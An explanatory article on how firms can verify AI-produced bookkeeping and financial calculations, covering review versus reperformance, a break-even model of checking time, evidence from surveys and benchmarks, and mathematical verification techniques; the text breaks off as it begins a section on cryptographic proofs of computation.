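# Checking AI work in finance and record-keeping when checking may mean redoing it

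## What counts as checking, and what counts as redoing?

Accounting turns documents such as invoices, bank statements and contracts into records of what a business owns, owes, earns and spends. Generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can now do much of this work, including reading the documents, proposing the records and drafting the reports. In a May 2026 survey of 725 US accounting professionals by the software company Intuit, 88% had used AI for at least one client service in the past year, according to IT-Online's *What AI changes about being an accountant* (2026). Someone still has to establish that the records are right.

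On present evidence, nobody can skip checking AI accounting work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 month-end accounting tasks from ten invented companies. The best model met 56.4% of the criteria that expert accountants wrote for a correct answer, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight of its attempts. The experts planted traps in the files, so an ordinary supplier invoice should be easier, but probably not easy enough for a firm to file the results unread.

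One complaint about AI in accounting is that it saves little if a person has to trace every AI-made entry back to its invoice. Alyona Mysko, a former chief financial officer who now runs the software company Fuelfinance, says in The Daily Upside's *Can AI Keep Its Time-Saving Promise to CFOs?*, "There's no return if you switch from doing every line to checking every line." In the same article, Aaron Levine, the finance chief of another software company, Prophix, says his team still reviews its automated bank reconciliations, but a process that used to take up a chunk of someone's day now takes minutes to review. Both work for companies that sell finance software, so neither is neutral. But they can both be right, because "checking" covers procedures that differ enormously in how much work they take and what they find.

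### One invoice, from the garage to the bank

For example, a firm might receive 1,000 supplier invoices a month, including one from a garage that replaced the clutch in its delivery van. That invoice shows a net price of 1,000, value-added tax (VAT, a sales tax that a business can usually reclaim) of 200, and a gross total of 1,200.

A person or model first has to read the three amounts, the supplier, the date and the work done on the garage's bill, and then choose an account. An account is a named category in the firm's books, such as "vehicle repairs" or "bank", and the full list is called the chart of accounts. A new clutch belongs in "vehicle repairs", which is an expense, while a new van would belong in "vehicles", which is an asset, something the firm owns and will go on using. An expense reduces this year's profit at once, whereas an asset reduces profit gradually over several years,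 so recording the clutch under "vehicles" can make this year's profit up to 1,000 too high.

With the amounts read and the account chosen, the bookkeeper posts a journal entry, the record of one transaction:

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle repairs | 1,000 | |
| VAT to reclaim | 200 | |
| Owed to suppliers | | 1,200 |

Debit and credit are the names of the two columns and don't mean bad or good. Bookkeepers write every transaction on both sides because every transaction has two aspects. Here the firm has received a repair and a right to reclaim some tax, and in return it owes the garage money. Debits increase expenses and assets, and credits increase debts and income. The two columns of an entry must have the same total.

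These entries go into the ledger, which is the full set of accounts. Adding up the entries in each account gives its balance. At the end of the month, the balance of "vehicle repairs" is the total cost of repairs, and the balance of "owed to suppliers" is what the firm has not yet paid them. This step is only addition, but AI models can still get it wrong. *FinBalance* (2026) tested models on bundles of accounting documents, and some wrote entries with the right accounts and amounts but then totalled them incorrectly.

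When the firm pays some weeks later, a new entry debits "owed to suppliers" with 1,200, which cancels the debt, and credits "bank" with the same amount. The bank keeps its own record of the payment, so the firm can now reconcile, which means comparing two records of the same events and explaining every difference. A payment dated the 30th in the ledger and the 2nd on the bank statement is a harmless difference in timing, but if the ledger has 1,200 and the bank has 2,100, somebody has made a mistake.

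### Software that follows rules, and software that predicts

Two kinds of software can do these steps. One is a deterministic program, which applies fixed rules and gives the same output for the same input. For example, a spreadsheet that adds 1,000 and 200 will return 1,200 every time.

A generative language model predicts text by computing a probability for every possible next piece. The software then picks one, usually with an element of chance, so the same question can get different answers. Engineers can remove this deliberate randomness by setting a control called temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable piece. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that even then, commercial services do not reliably give the same answer.

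How much outputs vary between identical runs depends on the model. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on financial tasks at temperature zero, 16 times per condition. Two small models returned identical text every time, while the largest was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. With so few runs, the plausible range for that last figure is 3.5% to 36%. The models are also now old, and one of the two consistent ones belongs to IBM, where both authors work. In a July 2026 survey of 270 finance leaders for the software vendor Datarails, reported in The Daily Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List*, 56% said members of their team had received materially different outputs from the same prompt and the same data.

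Repeatable results can still be wrong. A model can misread the garage's 1,000 as 7,000 in all sixteen of sixteen runs, and a deterministic program with the wrong VAT rate gets every invoice wrong. But a person can inspect the program's rule once and then know how it will treat every invoice to which the rule applies. A generative model has no such written rule to inspect, so its correct entry for invoice 412 is only some evidence that it will handle invoice 413 correctly.

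### What each check can find

Now suppose that a model has produced the entry for the clutch, and the firm wants to know whether it is right.

Reviewing means reading the output, with or without the invoice, but not producing it again. Recalculation repeats only the arithmetic on figures already extracted, such as confirming that 1,000 plus 200 makes 1,200. Reperformance repeats the whole procedure from the source document, here the invoice. A second person reads the amounts, chooses the account, writes the entry, and only then compares it with the model's.

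Two of these terms come from auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, defines recalculation as checking "the mathematical accuracy of information" and reperformance as the "independent execution" of procedures that the company's staff originally performed. Its closest term to reviewing is inspection, the examination of records and documents. Independence matters because a person who reads the garage's invoice with "vehicles" already on the screen is only deciding whether to object to that account, which is easier to do badly than choosing an account themselves.

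If the model misreads the gross total of 1,200 as 1,700, recalculation catches the error immediately, because 1,000 and 200 do not add up to 1,700. But if it misreads the net price of 1,000 as 7,000, and from that calculates VAT of 1,400 and a gross total of 8,400, the sums are all correct. The entry will pass recalculation, and a reviewer who sees only the entry will also accept it unless 8,400 seems high for a clutch. Someone has to look at the invoice to be sure the entry is right.

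Reading errors are too common to ignore. In *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), an extraction tool got 94% of invoice fields right, and 91% of the line items, the individual goods and services on the bill. If the error rate for amounts matched that of the average field, about 180 of the 3,000 amounts on the firm's 1,000 invoices would be wrong. Newer tools may well do better. The tool's output also passed 93% of consistency checks, such as whether net, tax and rounding add up to gross, but a record can pass these checks and still have the wrong supplier, the wrong date or wrong amounts that add up.

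A wrong account is harder to catch. If the model books the clutch under "vehicles", the debits still equal the credits and the payment still agrees with the bank. Recalculation cannot reveal the error, since the name of the account plays no part in the sum. A reviewer without the invoice will see nothing odd about a firm that owns a van spending money on vehicles. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to read "replace clutch" on the invoice and know the firm's policy. Reperformance should reveal it, because the two entries will differ, but someone then has to settle which is right. A second accountant who misunderstands the policy in the same way will make the same wrong entry.

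There is some reason to think that current models' errors are concentrated here. In *Crypto Accounting Bench*, Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem (2026) asked 12 models to reproduce 118 journal entries that seven organisations had posted for transactions in crypto-assets such as bitcoin. Counting each model's best attempt of three, the amounts matched the posted entry 97.8% of the time, but the key account was right only 56.3% of the time. Khattab and colleagues work for a vendor in this field, and they defined the "right" account as the one the organisation had used, out of a list with a median length of 569. The models also received the values as structured data rather than documents, so the 97.8% is weak evidence of how often they misread digits. Still, a firm that tested those entries by redoing the sums would have found very little wrong with them.

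Suppose the model skips the garage's invoice. There is no entry to review, and the other 999 balance. Tracing every entry back to its invoice, the check in the accountant's complaint, takes 999 readings and misses the error, even if the checker reperforms each entry, because the recorded entries are all correct. The checker has to start with the pile of invoices and look for each one in the ledger. If the invoice never reached the pile, that fails too, and the firm needs an outside record, such as the supplier's own statement of what it has billed. Auditors use the term completeness for whether everything that should be recorded has been, and the PCAOB standard makes the relevance of evidence depend partly on whether a procedure tests for understatement or overstatement. If the invoice did arrive, a program can detect the gap by counting 1,000 documents in and 999 entries out, without reading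 any of them.

### Who does the redoing?

AI research offers a more general form of the complaint. In a July 2025 post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei points out that some tasks are much easier to verify than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only moments to check. Other tasks have what he calls near-symmetry, meaning that verifying takes about as long as doing. His examples are adding two 900-digit numbers, where the check often takes the same work as the sum, and some data-processing programs, where following someone else's code and making sure it works takes as long as writing your own. For some tasks, verifying takes longer than doing, as when someone checks every fact in an essay.

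Before Wei's post, Cook (2024) had drawn the same practical conclusion in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, writing that an unreliable AI solution is acceptable if verifying it is far easier than generating it. The accountant's complaint is that checking a bookkeeping entry is nearly as hard as making it. Confirming the entry for the clutch requires reading the invoice and thinking about the account, which is the same work as making the entry.

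This is about right for the reading and the thinking, but it is misleading as a description of the whole job, as Wei's own example of adding 900-digit numbers shows. Mathematical shortcuts can test some calculations without repeating them, but without one, a person with a pencil has to check the sum by carefully doing it again, and could easily make a new mistake. A computer does the same addition in a tiny fraction of a second. Checking still takes about as much work as doing the sum, but this no longer matters, because the firm's actual cost is almost nothing even when the computer does the sum twice.

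So the effort of redoing work depends on who redoes it. A computer can add net and VAT again on all 1,000 invoices, or total the ledger again from its entries, with almost no effort, so there is no reason to limit these checks. A person who rereads all the invoices and chooses the accounts again has to spend the full time on it every month. A second AI model could also reread the invoices cheaply, but its agreement with the first is much weaker evidence that the work is correct if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

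Erik Nakamura, the finance chief of the publisher Daily Journal, makes a similar distinction in The Daily Upside's *Accounting's AI Boom Is Widening the Experience Gap*. When his reviewers check AI-assisted work, they ask whether the analysis reconciles with the underlying data and whether the accounting treatment is appropriate. A computer can do most of the comparing needed to answer the first question, but only someone who knows accounting can answer the second. In Nakamura's experience, AI saves time, but people still have to review the work, and the effort moves elsewhere.

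Wei's example of the data-processing program shows another way to save time. Reading a script that posts invoices may well take as long as writing it, but the firm reads it once and can then run it on every invoice. He also notes that preparation can make verification easier. Anyone with an answer key can mark a mathematics competition, and a programmer with good test cases can check code without reading it line by line. A bookkeeper could similarly keep a list of regular suppliers and their usual accounts, noting, for example, that a particular garage normally goes under "vehicle repairs". A deterministic program could then compare every new entry with the list and send only the mismatches to a person.

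Mysko similarly recommends keeping a log of what the software did and writing down which exceptions a person has to see. She told The Daily Upside that a team that once went through 3,000 rows is then left with 10. Whether this is safe depends on whether the rules can detect the kinds of error in the other 2,990 rows. A list of each supplier's usual accounts will flag a garage's invoice for a clutch if the model has booked it under "vehicles". But if the same garage sells the firm a van and the model books it under the garage's usual account, the list will miss the error.

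## When does checking use up the time that AI saves?

Whether checking every line is worthwhile depends mostly on how long the check takes compared with the task itself, so Mysko's remark that there is no return in it is true of only some tasks. A short calculation shows the relationship exactly.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a bookkeeper takes H minutes to reconcile a bank account by hand. With an AI model, she spends S minutes on set-up, including finding the documents, writing the instructions and waiting for the result, and then C minutes checking the output, which is right with probability p. Assume for now that her check catches every error, and that when she finds one she throws the output away and does the whole reconciliation by hand.

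She has to do the set-up and the check every time, but she does the manual work only when the output is wrong, which happens in a share 1 − p of cases. Her average time is therefore

S + C + (1 − p)H

AI saves time only if this total is less than H, which rearranges to

S + C < pH

The left-hand side is the time she spends on each check to find out whether the model has saved her manual work, and the right-hand side is the average amount of manual work it saves her.

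Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, setting up the model takes 5 minutes, and the model is right 90% of the time. Redoing the task when the model is wrong adds an average of 6 minutes. With a ten-minute check, the average total is 5 + 10 + 6 = 21 minutes, which saves 39 minutes. With a fifty-minute check, the total is 5 + 50 + 6 = 61 minutes, so doing the task by hand would be faster. Using the model breaks even when the check takes 49 minutes.

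If checking takes as long as doing, so that C equals H, AI can never save time, because p cannot exceed 1. Mysko is right in this case, and a better model does not help, because the bookkeeper must spend the full hour checking even if every output is correct. She may still benefit, since two independent versions of a reconciliation are more reliable than one. When checks are slow, shortening them saves much more time than improving the model. In the 61-minute example, raising the model's accuracy from 90% to 99% saves about 5 minutes, while cutting the check from 50 minutes to 10 saves 40.

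The answer also depends on what counts as one task. Suppose the bookkeeper gives the model a batch of 20 invoices, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right. The whole batch will be right only 12% of the time. If she redoes the whole batch whenever she finds an error, she will redo nearly nine batches in ten. If she redoes only the wrong invoices, she will redo an average of two per batch. So p is best measured for the smallest piece of work that someone can redo on its own. Set-up time, however, can be spread over many batches, because instructions written for January's invoices will probably work for February's, just as one reading of a script can cover all its later runs.

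### When the check misses errors

Real checks miss things. Let d be the detection rate, the share of errors that the check finds, and let L be the loss from an error that gets through, expressed in minutes of work. The average cost becomes

S + C + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L]

The bookkeeper still redoes the work when she finds an error, but each error she misses now adds L minutes. In the table below, L is 600 minutes, which might be the ten hours it takes to trace a mistake months later, amend a tax return and explain the mistake to the client. The other figures are as before, and the detection rates are only illustrative.

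| Check | Minutes of checking | Errors found | Average working time | Average cost including missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 5 | 65 |
| A glance | 2 | 20% | 8.2 | 56.2 |
| A careful check | 10 | 90% | 20.4 | 26.4 |
| Nearly a full repeat | 50 | 100% | 61 | 61 |

A glance ends up taking about 30 minutes more per task than a careful check. But a firm that looks only at working time will prefer the glance, because it seems to save 12 minutes more per task. Part of that apparent saving comes from errors that nobody notices, which cause no rework this month.

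The glance also makes the model seem more accurate than it is. The model is wrong 10% of the time, but the bookkeeper finds only a fifth of those errors, so she rejects 2% of the outputs. If the firm measures accuracy by her rejections, it will conclude that the model is right 98% of the time, and it may well check even less.

A weak check is sometimes the better choice, though. With these numbers, the glance is better when a missed error would cause less than about three hours of extra work. Recording a box of pens under the wrong office expense would cause far less than that.

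The comparison so far has ignored the bookkeeper's own mistakes. If 3% of the bookkeeper's reconciliations contained a ten-hour error, doing the job by hand would take 78 minutes on average, with 60 spent on the work and 18 lost to errors. Even with the fifty-minute check, using AI would then be better than doing the job by hand because it would lead to fewer errors, though it would save no working time.

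### Repairing instead of redoing

Mistakes can often be fixed without redoing the whole task. If the model has booked the garage's clutch under "vehicles", changing the account takes seconds once someone has spotted the mistake. If repair takes time R, R replaces H and the average time becomes S + C + (1 − p)R. In the example with a fifty-minute check, a five-minute repair cuts the average from 61 minutes to 55.5, so AI saves a little time. But quick repairs don't help when checking takes as long as doing the task, because the check alone takes the full hour.

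Some errors are also harder to repair than others. According to Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026), the checker may have to start over when a model gets a crucial field wrong, such as the supplier or property code. This is presumably because other fields depend on it. A repair can take longer than the original task if other people have already used the wrong figure in their own work.

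The same piece describes how PredictAP, an invoice-processing product, reduces checking by sending an invoice to a human reviewer only when the model has low confidence in its supplier, property or account. Suppose a fifth of tasks go to a person for the careful ten-minute check, so checking takes 2 minutes on average, no longer than the glance. If that fifth contains 80% of the model's errors, the average time per task, including time lost to missed errors, is about 28 minutes, nearly as good as checking everything carefully. But if the confidence scores are uninformative and the fifth contains only 20% of the errors, the average is about 57 minutes. Engineers call scores calibrated if, for example, outputs scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time. As Northeastern's article warns, good calibration describes the scores overall, so it can't guarantee that the score on a particular invoice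 is a good guide.

### What happens with measured times?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses measured times in the same break-even calculation. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations created the benchmark's tasks from their own work. Other experts then compared the models' results with a professional's, without being told which was which. Across the 220 tasks analysed, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do the work, and an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's version. These averages are across occupations, not specific to accountants.

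Patwardhan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, assumed that a professional tries the model, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result is not good enough. They took p to be the share of cases in which experts preferred the model's work to the human's. Their results, as multiples of the speed of a professional without AI, were:

| Model | Preferred to the professional's work | Speed with no review | Speed with one try and a review | Speed with repeated tries and reviews |
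|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a professional, but including the time to review it and redo the failures reduced the speedup to 1.12 times, or about 360 minutes instead of 404. With GPT-4o, the professional would have lost time. A review took 27% as long as the task, so a model had to win about 28% of comparisons for the professional to break even.

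These are 2025 models, and newer ones will probably win more often. But a higher win rate doesn't shorten the 109 minutes of review. If a model as fast as GPT-5 won every time, a professional who still reviewed everything would work only about 3.6 times as fast as before.

How much time AI saves depends heavily on how good the work has to be. When other experts reviewed a set of GPT-5's losing answers, only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was acceptable but subpar. If professionals redid only the bad and catastrophic work, the average time would fall from 360 minutes to roughly 185. But about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", and the calculation leaves out the damage such mistakes cause.

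The review time is also an imperfect measure of checking time. The graders were comparing pieces of work, which could take longer than reading one, but they did not have to verify every figure, which could take much longer still. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that they left out the time spent reviewing the professional's own work, though such review is common. Including it can change whether AI saves time. If the bookkeeper's manual reconciliation would get a ten-minute review anyway, the fair comparison is with 70 minutes rather than 60. An AI version that needs a fifty-minute check takes 62 minutes on average, so it now saves time.

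A programmer who writes as Glyph had already published the same break-even condition in *The Futzing Fraction* (2025). He adds up the time to write a prompt, run the model and check the answer, plus the price of the service converted into human time. He then divides the total by pH, the probability that the model is right multiplied by the time a person would take to do the task. A result above 1 means that using the model wastes time. For a 45-minute task with five minutes of writing, one of running and five of checking, the fraction is 0.49 if the model is right half the time, 0.98 if it is right a quarter of the time and 1.22 if it is right a fifth of the time.

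Glyph assumes that people keep trying until the model succeeds, whereas the bookkeeper gave up after one attempt. The break-even point is the same in both cases, because every attempt takes S + C and has the same chance of sparing her the manual work. But that chance stays the same only if each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. If the model misreads a faint invoice the same way each time, trying again wastes time.

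He also expects people to guess the inputs badly. Someone who once got four hours of work from a ten-minute prompt will remember it and forget the prompts that produced nothing, so people will tend to underestimate the checking time and overestimate p. He infers this from known biases rather than measurements of AI users, but it's a good reason to time the work before trusting anyone's impression of it.

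### What accountants' working hours show

Some of the best evidence from working accountants comes from Choi and Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting*. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms, in partnership with a company that sells AI-based accounting software. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients per week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. The economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes the study's finding that extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their working time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours a week, and more on communicating with clients and on quality assurance. Some of the saved time therefore probably went back into checking, but the gain in clients suggests that not all of it did.

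In the trial registration for *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), Choi and Xie note that the accountants' firms had chosen to use AI, and that better-run firms may both adopt new software early and serve more clients. They therefore planned an experiment that assigned AI help at random. In a pilot, participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. The pilot is better evidence that AI has an effect, but it covered a narrower task.

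The field data also measure speed much better than correctness. Choi and Xie count a 12% increase in the number of accounts in use as an improvement in reporting quality. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, gives the example of splitting payroll into categories such as bonuses and benefits, which is more informative if the split is right. But a model that spread transactions across the wrong accounts could also increase the number of accounts in use.

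The accountants' response to the software's uncertainty is more worrying. The software attached a confidence score to its suggestions. Murray reports that senior accountants stepped in when the score dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept even suggestions flagged as uncertain. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions even when it suggested diverging categories. Neither article reports how often they overrode it. But if low scores mark the suggestions most likely to be wrong, these accountants were accepting work where checking was most likely to find errors.

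Experienced accountants also seem to choose well which tasks to use AI for. Accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, which record income or costs before the money changes hands. A transaction's category is usually quick to check, but an accrual can require an estimate, and checking an estimate may mean making it again.

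A survey for the accounting software company Sage had less encouraging results. The research firm IDC interviewed 2,275 senior finance decision-makers and influencers by phone in February 2026, at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees. Sage's announcement, *Finance leaders demand AI transparency as 71% reject unexplained decisions* (2026), reports that 48% spend 15 or more hours a week verifying AI outputs and 19% spend 30 or more. Respondents estimated these hours themselves, and Sage benefits from the finding because it sells AI that it advertises as explainable and easy to verify. It is also hard to believe that so many senior managers spend 30 hours a week on checking, so some may have answered for their whole team.

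Even if the hours are right, they don't show whether AI saved time, because 15 hours of checking still saves time if it replaces 40 hours of work. A survey has to ask about both the time spent checking and the time saved. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes one such study by the document-software company Foxit. Executives estimated that AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and that validating its output took 4 hours 20 minutes, a gain of 16 minutes. Other users reported saving 3.6 hours and spending 3 hours 50 minutes, a loss of 14 minutes. Workday, which sells software for finance and personnel departments, put the loss at 37% of the time saved, counting only the time spent correcting, clarifying and rewriting poor outputs. These surveys cover office work in general, and they all rely on the kind of impression that Glyph distrusts. They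 are decent evidence that many people find checking a burden, but their estimates of its size are weak.

Sage's headline result was that 71% of the finance leaders surveyed would reject a tool that was 99% accurate if it could not explain its answers. The break-even condition makes this result easier to understand. On 1,000 invoices, the tool would make about ten wrong entries, and nobody would know which ten. If the only way to find them is to work through every invoice again, C is about equal to H and the tool saves no time. An explanation that points to the right line of the right document could make the check much shorter, provided that the reviewer looks at the document.

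### Will checking become the scarce part?

As models get faster and more accurate, S approaches zero and p approaches 1, so the average time approaches C. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy on this idea. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of producing work, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience, which cannot grow nearly as fast. In their theory, the amount of output people can verify then limits the economy.

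Catalini and colleagues model the cost of verifying a task as the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the truth comes out, divided by the expert's experience. A payment that doesn't match the bank statement will come to light within weeks, but a wrong tax treatment may stay hidden until an inspection years later. Experience reduces the cost because an experienced accountant can anticipate the inspector's objection. But experienced people also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, verification gets more expensive. Catalini and colleagues also worry that if AI does the routine work juniors have traditionally learned from, fewer of them will become experts who can check it.

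They expect many firms to skip the checks. A firm that files unverified accounts saves C immediately, while a lender who relied on the accounts may bear much of L. The weak check in the table can then actually be cheaper for the firm.

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, draws on their argument in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), but puts more weight on differences between tasks. He cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14%. He says the outputs were easier to evaluate because the tasks were standardised.

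The best objection to Catalini and colleagues is that the scarcity of human verification is partly true by definition. In their model, once a verification process becomes measurable, like a test that a program can run, it counts as production instead of verification. Human verification will therefore always look like the bottleneck. Their model does not measure how much checking is left for people or how fast that amount shrinks. These are what matter in practice, and they could be very different for bookkeeping and for choosing a business strategy.

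They also count the wait to learn whether the work was right as a cost of verification, which confuses C with L. An accountant spends a few minutes checking whether a clutch counts as a repair, and the firm then carries a small risk for three years, until the tax authority can no longer object. Better tools might shorten the check, while insurance could cover the risk even if the check took just as long.

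## Which calculations can be checked for less than it costs to repeat them?

AI saves the most time when its work is much easier to check than to do, as is inherently true of some calculations. An example is the internal rate of return, which companies use to compare investments. It is the yearly interest rate at which a project's future receipts, discounted for the time until they arrive, are worth exactly what the project costs.

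Suppose a machine costs 10,000 and brings in 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 at the end of its first, second and third years. A spreadsheet finds the rate by repeated trial, comparing the discounted receipts with 10,000 and adjusting the rate each time. But if a model claims that the answer is 8.9%, a single substitution tests it:

3,000/1.089 + 4,000/1.089² + 5,000/1.089³ ≈ 9,999

Changing the rate by 0.1 percentage points would move the total by about 20, so a gap of 1 means 8.9% is right to one decimal place.

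The substitution shows only that 8.9% solves this equation. If the model misread one of the receipts, its rate will be wrong but will still fit the misread figures. Some projects also have more than one internal rate of return. A quarry that costs 1,000 to open, earns 2,300 a year later and costs 1,320 to clean up the year after that has rates of both 10% and 20%, so a model that reports only 20% will pass the test.

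Solutions to simultaneous equations can also be checked with less work than it takes to find them. Suppose a factory's maintenance team costs 80,000 plus a fifth of the canteen's total cost, because it eats there, and the canteen costs 41,000 plus a tenth of the maintenance team's total, so each total depends on the other. If a model's answer is 90,000 for maintenance and 50,000 for the canteen, putting those numbers back into the equations gives 80,000 + 10,000 = 90,000 and 41,000 + 9,000 = 50,000, so both are right. For 100 departments that all serve one another, the standard method of solving the equations takes about 333,000 multiplications, while putting the answer back takes 10,000.

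### Testing a matrix product with random numbers

Multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, has no such obvious test, because the answer comes from a direct calculation rather than a search. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a test that uses random numbers and takes less computation than repeating the multiplication.

For example, suppose a firm has two shops and two products. The first shop sold 3 of product X and 2 of product Y, and the second sold 1 and 4. Call this table A. Table B holds the old and new prices, which are 10 and 12 for X, and 5 and 6 for Y. The product AB is a table of each shop's revenue at each set of prices:

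| | Old prices | New prices |
|---|---|---|
| First shop | 40 | 48 |
| Second shop | 30 | 36 |

Suppose a model returns a table C that has 63 in place of 36. Freivalds' test chooses a 0 or a 1 at random for each column of C. If it chooses 1 for both, it adds the two price lists, giving 22 for X and 11 for Y. It then calculates each shop's revenue at those combined prices, getting 88 and 66. The rows of the model's table add up to 88 and 93, so the table is wrong. In symbols, the test chooses a random list r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr.

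Choosing 0 for the old prices and 1 for the new ones also exposes the error. The other two choices use 0 for the new prices, so the error is multiplied by 0 and the table passes. The chance of missing the error is therefore one half.

The chance of missing the error is at most one half for any wrong table. Take a wrong entry in C, and suppose the random numbers for all the other columns have been chosen. Changing the last number from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in that entry's row by the size of the error, so the mismatch can't be zero in both cases. At least one of the two equally likely choices therefore exposes the error.

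Each repetition of the test with fresh random numbers halves the chance that a wrong table passes, so after 20 rounds that chance is less than one in a million. For matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, each round takes about 3 million multiplications, so 20 rounds take about 60 million, compared with a billion for multiplying the matrices by the schoolbook method.

The guarantee holds for any kind of mistake the model makes, as long as the random numbers don't depend on its answer. It also requires exact arithmetic, such as arithmetic on whole cents. With rounded decimals, the test has to allow small mismatches, so it can miss small errors.

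### Answers that come with a proof

A certifying algorithm returns its answer with evidence that a much simpler program can check. Planning problems are a good example. Suppose a workshop has 100 hours of labour and 80 boards. A table takes 2 hours and 1 board and earns 40, while a chair takes 1 hour and 1 board and earns 30. A model produces a plan for 20 tables and 60 chairs, which would earn 2,600. It is easy to confirm that this plan uses no more than the available hours and boards, but harder to confirm that no other plan earns more.

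Two extra numbers are enough to prove it. If each hour is valued at 10 and each board at 20, a table uses resources worth 40 and a chair 30, which is exactly what each earns. All the hours and boards together are worth 100 × 10 + 80 × 20 = 2,600, so no plan can earn more. The same two numbers prove that a target of 2,700 is out of reach, which nobody could establish by trying plans one at a time.

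Cook notes that linear programming, the branch of mathematics that solves such planning problems, produces these certificates generally. A powerful computer might find the solution and a phone could then verify it. A wrong certificate will fail the check whether it came from a reliable program or from a language model's guess.

In 1989 the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a way to check programs that return no certificate. Their program checker takes one input and the program's output, and may also run the program on other inputs. The checker must accept if the program is correct on every input, and must almost always reject if the output in question is wrong. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to run faster than any program that solves the problem, so that it could not redo the work.

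Sorting is one task that takes less work to check than to repeat. A firm might ask a model to put a million bank transactions in date order. Sorting them takes roughly 20 million comparisons, but confirming that each date is no earlier than the one before takes about a million. The checker must also confirm that the model hasn't dropped or altered a transaction. It can turn every row into a number using a randomly chosen scrambling rule, then compare the totals for the original and sorted lists. A missing transaction will almost certainly change the total.

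The nearest thing to a certificate in bookkeeping is a reference to the invoice line that supports an entry, but it doesn't prove the entry is right. A program can confirm that the words "replace clutch" are on the garage's invoice, but someone still has to decide whether a new clutch counts as a repair.

### Why an exact check of a total must read every figure

None of these methods helps with a plain sum, the most common calculation in a ledger. Suppose a checker reads 999 of 1,000 amounts and approves the correct total. If the skipped amount were 50 higher, the correct total would be too, but the checker would see the same information and still approve the old total. Avoiding this mistake every time requires reading all 1,000 amounts.

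Adding 1,000 numbers takes only 999 additions, so reading them is already most of the work. Freivalds' test also reads every number, all 3 million in the three large matrices, but it saves work because multiplying the matrices takes much longer than reading them.

The limit hardly matters when a computer is adding figures already in a file, but it does matter when the amounts are still on paper or in scanned invoices. The correct total depends on every invoice, so a firm can't use a mathematical shortcut to verify it exactly while leaving some unread. It could compare the total with a figure from someone else who has read them all, but then it relies on that person's reading.

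Before computers, clerks could check addition by casting out nines, which was easier than adding again, although it still used every figure. The clerk replaces each number with its remainder after division by 9, which is the same as the remainder of the sum of its digits. To check that 4,731 + 2,856 = 7,587, she adds the digits of the first number to get 15, which leaves 6, and the digits of the second to get 21, which leaves 3. She then adds 6 and 3 to get 9, which leaves 0. The digits of 7,587 add up to 27, which also leaves 0, so the total passes.

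But if she copies the total as 7,857, it also passes, because swapping digits does not change their sum. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9. Swapping the tens and units digits, for instance, turns 10a + b into 10b + a, a difference of 9(a − b). So when two records differ by a multiple of 9, as 2,100 and 1,200 do, bookkeepers look for swapped digits first.

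Division by 11 catches such swaps. To find the remainder, the clerk starts at the right and alternately adds and subtracts digits, so neighbouring digits have opposite signs. The two numbers in the example leave 1 and 7, so a correct total must leave 8.

| Total written down | Mistake | Remainder after dividing by 9 (should be 0) | Remainder after dividing by 11 (should be 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,587 | None | 0 | 8 |
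| 7,589 | One wrong digit | 2 | 10 |
| 7,857 | Neighbouring digits swapped | 0 | 3 |
| 8,577 | Digits two places apart swapped | 0 | 8 |

The last total passes both tests because it is wrong by 990, a multiple of both 9 and 11. If errors were spread evenly over all possible amounts, about one in 99 would pass both, but real errors are not. Division by 9 also misses a 0 misread as a 9.

Remainders are still useful for numbers that nobody can check by adding. An international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits, chosen so that the whole number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. If a model misreads one digit of a supplier's account number, a program can detect the error without seeing the invoice. This method can't detect a misread price, such as that of a clutch, because prices have no check digits.

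### Proving that a computer did the calculation

Cryptography offers a more general method that works for almost any program. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) describes a "verifier" who sends a program and an input to a "prover", such as a cloud company, and receives an output with evidence that the program produced it.

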